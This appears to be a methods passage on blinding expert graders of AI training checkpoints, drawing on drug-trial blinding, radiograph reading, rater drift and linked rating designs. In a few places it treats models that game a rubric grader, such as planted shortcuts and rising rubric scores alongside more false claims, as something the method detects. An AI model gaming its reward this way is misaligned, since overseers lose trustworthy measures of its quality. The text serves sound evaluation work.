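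A grader could be reluctant to score a later checkpoint below the best so far, even without a rule against it. Suppose six checkpoints are equally good, and their answers to any one prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 7 points. An expert who grades the answers in order and never scores one below the best so far would, on average, record a rise of about 9 points by the sixth checkpoint. This case is extreme, but a weaker reluctance would still produce some of the rise.

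### Why drug trials still hide the order

Trial readers still usually work without knowing the order. Landewé calls this the rule for controlled trials and justifies it mainly by the level of blinding, since readers then know neither the treatment nor the sequence. Hiding the order also makes errors visible, because the size and number of negative scores, where patients appear to improve, show how noisy the readings are. Readers who know the order tend to explain these scores away. He concedes that hiding the order usually weakens the progression signal, probably because readers who know the order are more confident about subtle changes. In 2005 he considered it unclear whether the benefit of blinding outweighs this loss.

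Whether readers should know the time order depends on the purpose of the comparison. In a drug trial that compares two groups of patients, the readers don't know who received which drug. If they expect everyone's joints to get worse and add 2 units to every patient's progression, the difference between the groups is unchanged. Landewé accepts that hiding the order is probably redundant for such comparisons, but considers it essential when the question is whether one group has changed over time, because any knowledge of the order then biases the scores towards what readers expect to see.

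Checkpoint grading compares scores over time with no second group, so graders' expectations about later checkpoints don't cancel out. The case for letting graders know the order is also weaker than it is for X-rays. Readers of X-rays look at the same joint twice, and Landewé notes that the damage scores of one patient's successive films often correlate above 0.9. Seeing the films together removes most of the variation unrelated to change. Two checkpoints' answers to the same prompt are separate pieces of writing, so an expert can't look for a small alteration in the same object. If two sets of scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation *r*, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*), which is 0.2σ² when *r* is 0.9 and 1.4σ² when *r* is 0.3. Without measuring *r* on the outputs being graded, there is no basis for assuming that grading answers in pairs brings the gains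 found with X-rays.

The FDA's *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018), non-binding guidance from the US drug regulator, calls blinding image readers to the treatment almost always critical. It recommends that in certain diseases readers also not know when an image was taken or what earlier images showed. It warns that readers who assess images throughout a long trial may drift from the criteria they trained on, and gives five examples of how to present images to them. The right-hand column of the table shows the equivalent of each for checkpoint grading.

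| FDA's example | Equivalent for checkpoints |
|---|---|
| One patient's images in the order taken | Each checkpoint's answer to a prompt in training order, one at a time |
| All of a patient's images at once, with dates | All checkpoints' answers to a prompt at once, labelled |
| All of a patient's images at once, in random order without dates | The same answers at once, shuffled and unlabelled |
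| Images from one date, shuffled among those of many other patients | Single answers shuffled among other prompts and checkpoints |
| Random order first, then known order, with the first scores locked and every change recorded | Shuffled answers first, then a second look with labels |

The last example, which the FDA calls hybrid, offers a way to address both sensitivity and bias. Developers measure the gap between checkpoints from the locked grades, and the second look lets experts catch what they missed. If grades rise on the second look for late checkpoints but not for early ones, developers can check which changes refer to something in the text. The hybrid order requires a second reading, so a team would probably use it on a sample.

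### Trials with two sets of assessors

X-ray studies show how knowing the order of the images affects scores, but few can show how much of the effect is bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected more direct evidence from randomised trials in which assessors who knew each patient's treatment and assessors who didn't both judged the same outcome. Because both results come from the same trial, differences between trials can't explain a discrepancy between them.

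Their first review, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), covers 21 trials with 4,391 patients, mostly with outcomes that required judgment. For each trial they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors by the one from the blinded assessors. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors made treatments look better on average. For example, where blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find about 0.51. Results varied widely between trials, and in some the unblinded assessors were less favourable than the blinded ones. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) found a similar bias in 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations on average (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40).

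The 2012 review also found that blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on most patients, and that the bias came from a few reclassified patients. The same would hold for pass/fail grades. An expert who changes 3 borderline verdicts in 100, all in the expected direction, agrees with an unbiased colleague 97% of the time and still moves the pass rate by 3 points. High agreement between two experts is therefore weak evidence that expectation has affected neither of them.

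If expert grades have a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.23 standard deviations is 2.3 points, roughly the day-to-day difference in severity that Congdon and McQueen found among essay markers. The effect could be smaller or larger when experts grade checkpoints. Clinicians in a trial may care more about a patient's recovery than an expert cares about a model's progress, but an expert who works for the developer may care a good deal.

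The larger MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) has since challenged the idea that unblinded assessment has an effect on average. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* compared blinded with unblinded trials of the same treatment, using 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes reported by an observer, the ratio of odds ratios for unblinded assessors was 0.86, with a 95% credible interval from 0.57 to 1.27. The study found no evidence of an average difference for unblinded patients or healthcare providers either.

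The interval from 0.57 to 1.27 includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it also includes the 2012 review's estimate of 0.64, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. MetaBLIND compares different trials, and a trial that blinds its assessors may also differ in size, patients or general care. Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two sets of assessors within the same trial, but researchers may be more likely to use two sets when they already fear bias. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method and recommend that trials keep blinding as a safeguard until others have repeated the study. The case for blinding is easier to make in checkpoint grading, because hiding a step number takes almost no effort and no patient's care depends on it.

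### Blinding a checkpoint campaign

*Reproducibility and sensitivity to change of various methods* (Maheu, Cadet and colleagues, 2005) describes a procedure that adapts well to grading checkpoints. Two readers measured the joint space in 50 patients' hip X-rays, taken three years apart. Each patient's films were in a coded envelope, with a randomly assigned letter, A or B, in place of each date. The readers measured everything twice, at least 15 days apart, and the sets had new codes the second time (1 to 50 for the first reading, 51 to 100 for the second) so that neither reader could recognise a set by its label. Other people did the randomising and labelling.

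For a checkpoint campaign, the steps could be as follows.

1. A coordinator who does no grading draws the outputs and gives each one a random code. The key that links codes to checkpoints stays in a file that the experts can't open.
2. The coordinator removes everything that dates an output, including the checkpoint's name, the step count, the name of the training run, the date of generation and the reward. File names, folder names and modification times need the same treatment. So does the rubric grader's score, which would also pull the expert's grade towards it.
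3. The experts receive outputs from several checkpoints in one shuffled queue, because a code can't hide the order if each session contains a single checkpoint.
4. If an output returns for another reading, it has a new code and a new place in the queue.
5. Whoever answers the experts' questions doesn't have the key either. A coordinator who knows that an output is from the last checkpoint may answer a question about it differently.
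6. The experts receive the same instructions in every session and hear nothing about reward curves, earlier gaps or suspected hacking until the campaign is over.
7. Each grade is final once the expert submits it, and only then does the coordinator join the grades to the key.

The sampling settings belong on the list in step 2 if they changed between checkpoints. *Phantom studies in medical imaging (PSMI)*, a guide to studies that scan test objects, recommends hiding the equipment and the image-processing settings from the people who read the images, for a similar reason.

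When a team compares two training runs, the run's name needs to be hidden from graders as much as the step count does. *Spinal radiographic progression over 2 years in ankylosing spondylitis patients*, by Braun, Haibel and colleagues, similarly compared patients on a newer drug with a historical group on older ones. The two readers knew neither the order of the X-rays nor which group a patient belonged to.

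Some of the people who know the model best make poor blinded graders. The FDA advises sponsors to avoid readers with another role in the trial that might bias them. In Wang and colleagues' study, two authors graded the validation sample. Hiding the training step from such graders is worthwhile, but they still know what the researchers hope to find and which features the study's planted preferences would produce.

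### How an output gives away its age

Clues inside the text remain after labels are removed. The FDA asks sponsors to keep readers from learning about "image signatures", features of an image that reveal what blinding was meant to hide. Its example is a scan that combines a tracer's uptake with a picture of the brain. If uptake is more common in older people, a reader who notices an ageing brain may expect to see uptake.

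Reinforcement learning routinely produces signatures of this kind, such as the very long answer to the fever question and the emojis of Meta's chat characters. Other policies learn a fixed set of headings, a closing offer of further help, or a sentence announcing that the answer is complete. An expert who has read a few hundred outputs will notice that some are long and heavily formatted while others are short and plain, and can guess which came later.

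People can apparently see such features, because Wang and colleagues' labellers agreed closely on the visibility of a planted shortcut. This makes blinding harder, since graders can use a visible feature that grows with training to infer how late a checkpoint is. But the labellers knew which shortcut to look for, and an expert who had to discover it would probably be slower.

Hiding names may not stop graders from recognising different companies' models. In GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, experienced professionals compared work by models and by people without being told who had produced it. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. A grader who sees many such files could learn to recognise a model by its layout. Work from neighbouring checkpoints of one model looks more alike than work from two companies' models, but work from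 the first and last checkpoints may not.

Developers have a few ways to reduce these clues, none of which is free.

The easiest way to keep style from revealing the checkpoint is to display every output in the same typeface and layout, with headings, lists and emojis treated identically. This is safe only where the rubric gives no credit for presentation. Having a language model rewrite all outputs in one style hides more, but the model may correct an error, drop a qualification or finish an incomplete thought, and the experts would then be grading its work as well. Selecting outputs of similar length from each checkpoint hides differences in length without any editing. If most late answers are long, though, the short ones are unusual, and their grades don't represent the checkpoint.

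Another approach is to leave the stylistic differences in place but keep experts from working out which outputs came first, so that they can't apply their expectations about training. The coordinator can avoid telling experts which features training tends to amplify, and can mix in outputs from other runs or from an early checkpoint instructed to write at length, so that a long answer no longer implies a late checkpoint. Experts who know about model training may still guess the order, since it is common knowledge that models become wordier with training.

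### Testing whether the blind held

The simplest test of blinding is to ask experts, after they submit the grade for an output, whether it came from early or late in training, with "can't tell" as an option. The question should appear only for a random part of the queue near the end of the campaign, because it prompts experts to start looking for clues.

Clinical trials use a blinding index to compare such guesses with chance. The version by Bang, Ni and Davis, from *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials* (2004), gives each group its own index:

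index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "can't tell"

The blinding index is 0 if experts guess at random whether outputs are early or late, 1 if they are always right and −1 if they are always wrong. Calculating it separately for early and late outputs matters because an expert who always answers "late" scores 1 on the late outputs and −1 on the early ones, even if they can't tell the two apart.

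Suppose that experts guess the age of 100 early and 100 late outputs. They call 40 of the early outputs early and 30 late, and can't tell for 30, so the index is (40 − 30)/100 = 0.10. They call 60 of the late outputs late and 15 early, and can't tell for 25, which gives 0.45. The standard error is the square root of (*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)/*n*, where *p* and *q* are the shares of correct and wrong guesses and *n* is the number of answers. That comes to about 0.08 for the early outputs and 0.07 for the late ones. The early index is compatible with chance, and the late one is far above it. (Several guesses by the same expert are not independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

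This result doesn't prove that style has leaked. If the model really improved, an expert who grades well and assumes that training works will call good outputs late and poor ones early, and be right more often than not. To check whether style also gives the checkpoint away, the developers can compare outputs that received the same grade. If quality is the expert's only clue, early and late outputs that passed will look the same to the expert, who will call each group "late" equally often. The indices for the early and late outputs then add up to about zero, whatever the expert believes about training. Splitting the same 200 guesses by grade might give these figures.

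| | Early outputs: right / wrong / can't tell | Index | Late outputs: right / wrong / can't tell | Index | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 12 / 18 / 10 | −0.15 | 42 / 6 / 12 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Failed | 28 / 12 / 20 | 0.27 | 18 / 9 / 13 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| All | 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.10 | 60 / 15 / 25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The sums are almost as large within each grade as overall, so the experts were using something other than pass or fail to guess the checkpoint. With a finer rubric score, the developers can use narrower bands, because outputs that passed easily may seem to come from a later checkpoint than those that barely passed. Asking experts which feature they recognized would help to find what reveals the checkpoint.

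X-ray researchers have similarly separated questions about quality and time. In *Expert agreement confirms that negative changes in hand and foot radiographs*, van der Heijde, Landewé and colleagues (2007) showed seven experienced readers 64 pairs of joint images in hidden order. At least five of the seven agreed on which image was better in 77% of cases and on the sequence in 58%, which the summary describes as only slightly better than chance. A researcher who knew the sequence had chosen roughly equal numbers of joints that got worse, joints that healed and joints that changed little, so readers couldn't work out the order by assuming that the worse image came second.

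When the readers saw the whole hand or foot and had to say directly whether it showed progression or repair, a majority chose repair in only 9 of the 64 cases. Yet their judgments of the single joints, combined with the true order, implied repair in 28. Of the 19 cases they missed, they called eight progression and did not agree on eleven. This may be partly because the rest of the hand showed something different from the single joint. But one would also expect this result from people who have spent their careers watching joints deteriorate. Experts who have to say whether a model got better or worse may lean towards "better" in the same way, which is a good reason to ask them for grades and leave the comparison to the coordinator.

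If blinding fails, experts can tell early outputs from late ones, but this may not change their grades. Developers can test whether it does with the design of the trials in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' reviews. Two randomly formed groups of experts grade the same outputs from an early and a late checkpoint, and only one group sees the step numbers. The effect of knowing the order is the difference between the groups in how much their grades change from the early checkpoint to the late one. If one group is simply harsher, it is equally harsh at both checkpoints, so its harshness cancels out.

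The test needs a fair number of outputs. If the difference between the two groups' grades for an output has a standard deviation of 8 points, then with 100 outputs per checkpoint the standard error is 0.8 for the average difference and about 1.1 for the change in that average between two checkpoints. An effect of 2.3 points, the size the 2013 review suggests, would barely be detectable. Using 400 outputs per checkpoint would halve the standard errors.

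Showing experts the true step numbers would leave the old dispute about X-rays unresolved, because the informed experts might be seeing real faults or improvements that the others missed. Random labels would settle it, because if experts still give higher grades to outputs marked "late", expectation accounts for the entire difference. This requires misleading the experts, so a team should get their agreement beforehand that some labels in a separate practice session will be false, and should keep those grades out of the campaign's record.

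## Mixing old and new checkpoints in the grading queue

The shuffled queue that blinding requires also helps developers measure drift. When experts grade outputs from two checkpoints in one session, they apply the same standard to both, so a change in that standard since the last session can't explain a difference between the two mean scores. How much developers learn depends on which checkpoints they include in each session.

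### Three schedules

The table shows three ways to spread four checkpoints over four sessions. Each cell lists the checkpoints whose outputs the experts grade in that session.

| Schedule | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint per session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One block at the end | – | – | – | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Mixed sessions | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

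Grading one checkpoint per session is cheap and gives a result soon after each checkpoint appears. But anything that changes between sessions also changes between checkpoints. The developers have only four mean expert scores, which are too few to determine four levels of quality and three amounts of drift.

Grading all four checkpoints in a single shuffled block at the end removes this confusion. The experts apply their current standard to all four, and any fatigue affects all four alike. But training is over by then, so a team that decides every 50 steps whether to continue, using a rule like Ye and Benton's, would have no expert grades to decide with. The block is better suited to a final audit.

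In mixed sessions, the experts grade the newest checkpoint together with ungraded outputs from earlier checkpoints. Statisticians call this design triangular because the filled cells form a triangle. It gives ten means for the same seven unknowns. Developers can easily get ungraded outputs by storing more than they need at first or by having a saved checkpoint write new ones.

### Solving the smallest case by hand

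The usual model adds three parts:

grade = quality of the checkpoint + drift in the session + noise

Take two checkpoints and two sessions, and write *E*₁₂ for the experts' mean on checkpoint 1 in session 2. Drift is zero in session 1 by definition. Leaving out noise, the three means are

*E*₁₁ = *Q*₁

*E*₁₂ = *Q*₁ + *d*₂

*E*₂₂ = *Q*₂ + *d*₂

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the drift, *d*₂ = *E*₁₂ − *E*₁₁. Subtracting the second from the third gives the change in quality, *Q*₂ − *Q*₁ = *E*₂₂ − *E*₁₂, which uses only grades from session 2. The table applies this to the two invented campaigns from earlier, where drift either looked like grader decay or hid it.

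| | Imitation | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1, graded in session 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Checkpoint 1, graded in session 2 | 55 | 66 |
| Checkpoint 2, graded in session 2 | 65 | 66 |
| Drift in session 2 | −5 | +6 |
| Quality of checkpoint 2 | 70 | 60 |
| Rubric grader's mean for checkpoint 2 | 72 | 68 |
| Grader bias at checkpoint 2 (2 at checkpoint 1) | 2 | 8 |

Including a few old outputs in session 2 is enough to show that the grader is consistent in one case but has drifted by 6 points in the other.

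Developers who only want to measure decay don't need to estimate the drift. Within session 2, the measured gap is *b*₂ − *d*₂ for the new outputs and *b*₁ − *d*₂ for the old ones. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves *b*₂ − *b*₁, which is the decay. In the masking campaign, the gaps are 2 and −4, so the decay is 6. This works only if the rubric grader is the same model throughout.

Comparing gaps also reduces noise, because the quality of each output affects both scores. If the expert and grader scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points and their correlation is 0.8, the gap between them on a single output has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. With 100 new and 25 old outputs, the standard error of the estimated decay is 1.4 points, which is small enough to make a decay of 6 points obvious but not one of 2 points. The 25 old outputs contribute four-fifths of the variance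 of this estimate, so doubling them helps more than doubling the new ones.

### A precedent from drug trials

Medical statisticians have studied this design in platform trials, in which several drugs share one control group and new drugs can join while the trial is running. Control patients enrolled before a drug joined may differ from later ones because standards of care and the mix of patients change. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with one term for each treatment and one for each period, where a new period begins whenever a drug enters or leaves. This is the model above, with treatments in place of checkpoints and periods in place of sessions.

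Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, work out how much the earlier patients contribute. In checkpoint terms, suppose session 1 contains checkpoints 1 and 2, session 2 contains checkpoints 1, 2 and 3, and checkpoints 1 and 2 have the same number of outputs in both sessions. The model's estimate of the improvement from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 3 is then

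(*E*₃₂ − *E*₁₂) + ¼[(*E*₂₁ − *E*₁₁) − (*E*₂₂ − *E*₁₂)]

Suppose checkpoints 1 and 2 have mean scores of 60 and 64 in session 1, and checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 have means of 57, 60 and 66 in session 2. Within session 2, checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 1 by 66 − 57 = 9 points. Checkpoint 2 beat checkpoint 1 by 4 points in session 1 but only 3 in session 2, which suggests that the session 2 sample of checkpoint 1 scored slightly high by chance. The model therefore adds a quarter of that one-point discrepancy to the 9 points, giving 9.25.

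Using the earlier session this way cuts the variance of the estimate for checkpoint 1 in session 2 by 25%. Adding more outputs to session 1 can raise that reduction to at most 50%. But the estimate is biased whenever the experts' drift differs between checkpoints 1 and 2. If they become 4 points harsher on checkpoint 2 alone, the estimate is off by 1 point. When Bofill Roig and colleagues allowed the trend in the first drug to differ, their formula no longer used the earlier controls, only the comparison within the period.

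Bofill Roig, König and colleagues warn in their 2022 commentary, *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, that trials are seldom large enough to detect such unequal trends. They consider controls from the same period more reliable if the assumption of equal trends can't be justified on other grounds. Such controls protect checkpoint grading less well than they protect trials, where a patient's recovery doesn't depend on a grader's standard. An expert whose standard has changed may apply it differently to old and new outputs even within one session.

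### What has to be true

The model relies on three assumptions, which are random order within a session, comparable prompts, and drift that affects old and new outputs alike.

Random order matters because experts' grading can change within a session, as it did for the examiners at Keele University. If a team put the old outputs first, a similar shift would affect the new ones and look like a loss of quality. Simple shuffling can still leave most of the 25 old outputs in one half of the queue. Blocks of five, each with four new outputs and one old one in random order, spread them evenly. Bofill Roig and colleagues similarly rely on balanced blocks to keep their test valid when a trend isn't stepwise.

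The simplest way to make prompts comparable is to have every checkpoint answer the same set. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled prompts and checkpoints to study how rubric scores related to false claims, answers with higher scores seemed to contain no more false claims, or even fewer, because hard prompts had both lower scores and more errors. When they compared each prompt only with itself across checkpoints, higher scores went with more false claims. In a grading queue, old outputs that answer easier prompts would make the experts look more lenient than they are. If the developers add new prompts halfway through the campaign, the old checkpoints need to answer those too.

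The assumption that drift affects old and new outputs alike is the hardest to defend. In the earlier example, experts grade only half as far from 60 as before, so checkpoint 1 still gets 60 in session 2. The estimated drift is then zero, and the model does not remove the 5 points of apparent grader decay at checkpoint 2. The halved spread of the old outputs' grades would still be a clue that the grading had changed.

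Interpreting one criterion more strictly causes a similar problem if only late checkpoints have learned to partly meet it, because the new outputs then lose many more marks than the old ones.

With three or more checkpoints, the spare means allow a rough test of whether drift is uniform. If it is, the difference between the measured gaps of checkpoints 1 and 2 should be the same in session 3 as in session 2. With 25 old outputs per checkpoint and the spreads assumed above, the standard error of the change between sessions is 2.3 points, so a change would have to reach about 4.5 points to be distinguishable from noise.

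*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* includes a test of this type. One annotator's rate jumped between batches, but the difference the researchers were tracking between groups of passages showed no detectable change for that annotator (*p* = .54) or the other (*p* = .82). This is encouraging, though the test may have been too weak to detect a change.

Pass/fail grades need a different scale, because the same rise in the pass mark cut one pass rate from 54% to 44% in the earlier example but another only from 90% to 85%. In log odds, the logarithm of passes divided by fails, the two drops are nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.46. Bofill Roig and colleagues use log odds for pass/fail outcomes, and they caution that a trend equal on another scale doesn't guarantee a valid test on the log-odds scale.

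Developers must also choose how to model drift over time. Krotka and colleagues compared separate steps for each period with smooth curves. Curves gained some precision when the trend was smooth, but steps were the most robust for trends of any shape, particularly sudden ones, provided the trend was equal in all arms. Because experts' standards can change suddenly between sessions, giving each session its own drift term is the safer default.

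### Overlap between experts

So far the experts have been a single group, but in a long campaign people join, leave and miss sessions, and some grade more harshly than others. Suppose experts A and B grade sessions 1 and 2, and C and D grade sessions 3 and 4, with one checkpoint per session. The mean is 65 in session 2 and 61 in session 3. Either the model got worse or C and D are harsher, and more grading under this plan can't show which. The same problem arises in Winsteps' *Subsets.txt*, a worked example from a publisher of rating-analysis software, where a candidate called Betty got the highest score from a pair of judges who shared no candidates with the other pairs.

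You can check a plan by drawing a point for each expert and each session, and a line wherever an expert graded in a session. The graph is connected if you can follow the lines from any point to any other. Here, A and B's points form one piece, and C and D's form another. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that the analyst can raise or lower every estimate in one piece by the same amount without changing how well the model fits the data. Software may still print a single set of estimates, even though infinitely many others fit equally well.

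Now suppose B also grades part of session 3, with outputs assigned to experts at random. B's mean score is 65 in session 2 and 64 in session 3, where C and D average 60. C and D are therefore 4 points harsher than B, and the new checkpoint is 1 point worse than the last. The graph is connected, but only B links the two sessions, so the comparison between checkpoints assumes that B's standard stayed the same. If B became 3 points harsher between the sessions, the checkpoint improved by 2 points.

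Old-checkpoint samples link grading sessions even if the experts' standards change. Even if C and D are both new, they grade old and new outputs in the same session, so their severity becomes part of that session's drift. Every expert should then get the same proportion of old outputs. If C graded mostly new outputs and D mostly old ones, the difference in severity between them would look like a difference between checkpoints.

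Overlap within a session is still useful because it shows which expert differs from the others. Having two people grade everything is the most informative arrangement, but also the most expensive. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, conclude that when most items can get only one grade, it is best for all raters to score one common linking set. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, tried this in a test of spoken English. Six benchmark recordings scored by every rater were enough to put all raters and candidates on one scale. The links were most stable with high-scoring recordings and least stable with low-scoring ones.

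*Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large linkage set that covers the whole range of scores. This probably suits checkpoint grading better than relying on high scorers, because quality is supposed to move along the scale during the campaign. The same study found that two human scores connect a design better than one human and one automatic score, so running the rubric grader on every output is a poor substitute for a second expert.

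Partial overlap can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* starts from a plan in which 12 judges each rate three essays by each of 32 candidates, for a total of 1,152 ratings. A linked plan needs 180 ratings, and a minimal plan, with one judge per essay, needs 96. The minimal plan is still connected, but each essay's score includes all of one judge's random error, which averaging over 12 judges would reduce by a factor of about 3.5.

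Plans also fail in practice. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that unsupervised raters may not change partners as intended, and advises analysts to start analyzing when the first ratings arrive, while the problem can still be fixed. After rating ends, the only remedy is to make an assumption, for instance that the two groups of raters are equally severe or that the two groups of candidates are equally good. The second assumption would defeat the purpose of a checkpoint campaign, which is to test whether the checkpoints are equally good.

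### An interviewing agent and its reviewers

Zhang and Esposito's working paper *Reliability of AI Agents* (October 2026) is the fullest recent example of what overlap can achieve and of its limits. It studies an AI agent that holds live job interviews by voice and video for micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and other remote work. Between late March and late August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. The rubric had nine parts, including latency, interruptions and audio quality, which the researchers averaged into an index expressed in standard deviations.

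Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and took roughly half of each batch. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch. The model is the same as the one used here, but with the roles changed, so a score equals the agent's state in that batch, plus the reviewer's severity, plus noise. The later batches contained no old recordings. A's presence in every batch and the nine batches that A and B shared connect the graph.

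On the same batches, B gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The raw scores therefore understated the improvement between 9 May and 10 August, when the adjusted index rose by 0.48 but the raw average rose by only 0.13. B scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the August batch (43%), and 43% of 0.79 is 0.34, which accounts for almost all of the 0.35 difference.

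Over the whole period, the raw trend was almost zero, at 0.002 standard deviations per month. After adjustment it was 0.102. The trend in A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, was 0.124.

One correction per reviewer would not have been enough for every purpose, because B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on latency but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure. They disagreed mostly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed on events such as a frozen picture. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A, despite being stricter overall. In checkpoint grading, a correction based on total scores could similarly hide a problem on a single criterion or make one appear where there is none.

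The gap between the reviewers also varied, from 0.53 in one batch to 0.90 in another, by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.015). Zhang and Esposito consider constant severity a fair approximation for measuring change over months but a poor one for measuring the level of any single batch. The variation implies that at least one reviewer's standard shifted during the summer.

The researchers admit that they can't distinguish a drift common to both reviewers from a change in the agent's performance. A's own scores can't settle the question, because A would have drifted too. If both reviewers had become 0.1 standard deviations more lenient each month, the adjusted trend would look the same even if the agent had not improved. The researchers assume that the standard was stable, which they consider plausible because the rubric and the reviewers stayed the same. Evidence on essay markers and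 examiners gives less reason for confidence, since their standards often shifted even when the people and criteria did not change.

The timing of the improvement adds to the doubt. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded change to the live agent. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of that change, an unrecorded change, or a shift in who was being interviewed. A change in reviewer A's standard could also explain the jump, because A had just begun to share the work with B.

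Other evidence suggests a real improvement. Candidates' support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, and the rubric scores improved mainly in areas that engineers had worked on. The tickets support the direction of the change, as the researchers say, but not its size. Grading old recordings alongside new ones would have tested the size directly. Scores of individual recordings had a standard deviation of 0.89, so the mean score of 25 previously unscored March recordings in each later batch would have had a standard error of about 0.18, and a few batches together could have revealed a shared shift of half a standard deviation.

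The paper also recommends treating each version of a model judge as a separate rater. If a provider updates the rubric grader during a campaign, developers can measure the difference by running both versions on the same outputs, as long as the old one is still available.

### What old outputs cost

Suppose each session includes 100 new outputs and 25 from every older checkpoint on the list. The table shows how many old outputs the experts have to grade over a whole campaign.

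| Older checkpoints in each session | Campaign of 4 (400 new outputs) | Campaign of 12 (1,200 new outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | 75 | 275 |
| The previous one only | 75 | 275 |
| The first and the previous one | 125 | 525 |
| All of them | 150 | 1,650 |

The full triangle is practical for four checkpoints but takes more grading than is worthwhile for twelve. Including only the previous checkpoint takes little grading, but errors accumulate with each step. With the spreads assumed earlier, the standard error of the decay is 1.4 points for one step and 4.7 points over eleven steps. Keeping the first checkpoint in every session holds the standard error at 1.4 points throughout.

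Zhang and Esposito report that reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month over six months. If that covered all 3,521 recordings the reviewers scored, including tests before release, scoring each one cost about $13. At that rate, grading 525 old outputs would add about $7,000. Physicians grading long medical answers would cost more.

Showing experts several answers to the same prompt at once may save time. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) tested this with machine translations. Annotators spent less time on each item when they saw two systems' translations side by side than when they saw one. Showing more than two saved no further time per item, and three at a time gave the best balance of speed and consistency. Long answers may be harder to keep in mind than translated segments, and seeing answers side by side encourages experts to compare them with each other when the rubric requires a separate judgment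 of each.

Teams should also avoid averaging all of a checkpoint's grades across sessions. Suppose the experts become 2 points harsher each session in the four-checkpoint triangle. Checkpoint 1 has 100 grades from session 1 and 25 from each later session, so its average drift is −1.7 points. Checkpoint 4's grades all come from session 4, so its drift is −6 points. Comparing the two averages would understate the improvement by 4.3 points. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* describes the same problem in trials whose ratio of treated to control patients changes over time. Teams can avoid this problem by estimating the drift for each session.

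Grades for old outputs can remain useful after the grading session. *HERO* (2026) proposes using annotations from earlier evaluation rounds, some with verified labels, to reduce both bias and noise in current estimates. It notes that most methods for handling differences between annotators work within a single round.

### Contrast created by the mixture

Old outputs may look worse beside new ones than they did alone. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate speech synthesis systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The old systems scored a point lower than they had in 2013.

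In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with ratings of 187 systems and ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. Listeners tended to use the whole scale however good the samples were. In the test with 11 systems, some samples got the lowest mark, although no sample from those systems had received it in the full set. The worst of the 11 systems scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the full set. Part of that drop may correct an inflated original score, because the researchers chose systems by their original scores and suspect that this one's was unreliable.

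Listeners also missed small differences when the systems varied widely in quality. Among the 11 best systems, they reliably told apart only 2 pairs in the full set but 25 in the small test. Adding very poor outputs from the first checkpoint could likewise make it harder for experts to tell two late checkpoints apart.

The mixed schedule corrects for a lower standard that applies to the whole session, since this becomes part of the drift, but it does not correct for a change in the gap between old and new checkpoints' grades. In the earlier examples, a grade was 0.7*Q* + 0.3*M* under assimilation and *Q* + 0.3(*Q* − *M*) under contrast, where *M* is the mean quality of recent outputs. In a shuffled session, *M* is the same on average for old and new outputs, so it cancels out of the comparison. Assimilation still multiplies the difference between checkpoints by 0.7, and contrast multiplies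 it by 1.3.

For neighbouring checkpoints 4 points apart, the experts would record a difference of 2.8 or 5.2 points, an error of 1.2. For checkpoints 20 points apart, the error would be 6 points, and under assimilation it would look like grader decay. The same assumptions gave an error of at most 2.4 points when experts graded one checkpoint per session. The real distortion may be much smaller, since 0.3 was an upper estimate, but it affects the comparison with the first checkpoint most, and that comparison protects best against accumulating error. If the queue includes both the first and the previous checkpoint, developers can compare the change measured directly from the first checkpoint with the sum of the changes between neighbours. A large disagreement is a warning that at least one of the two is unreliable.

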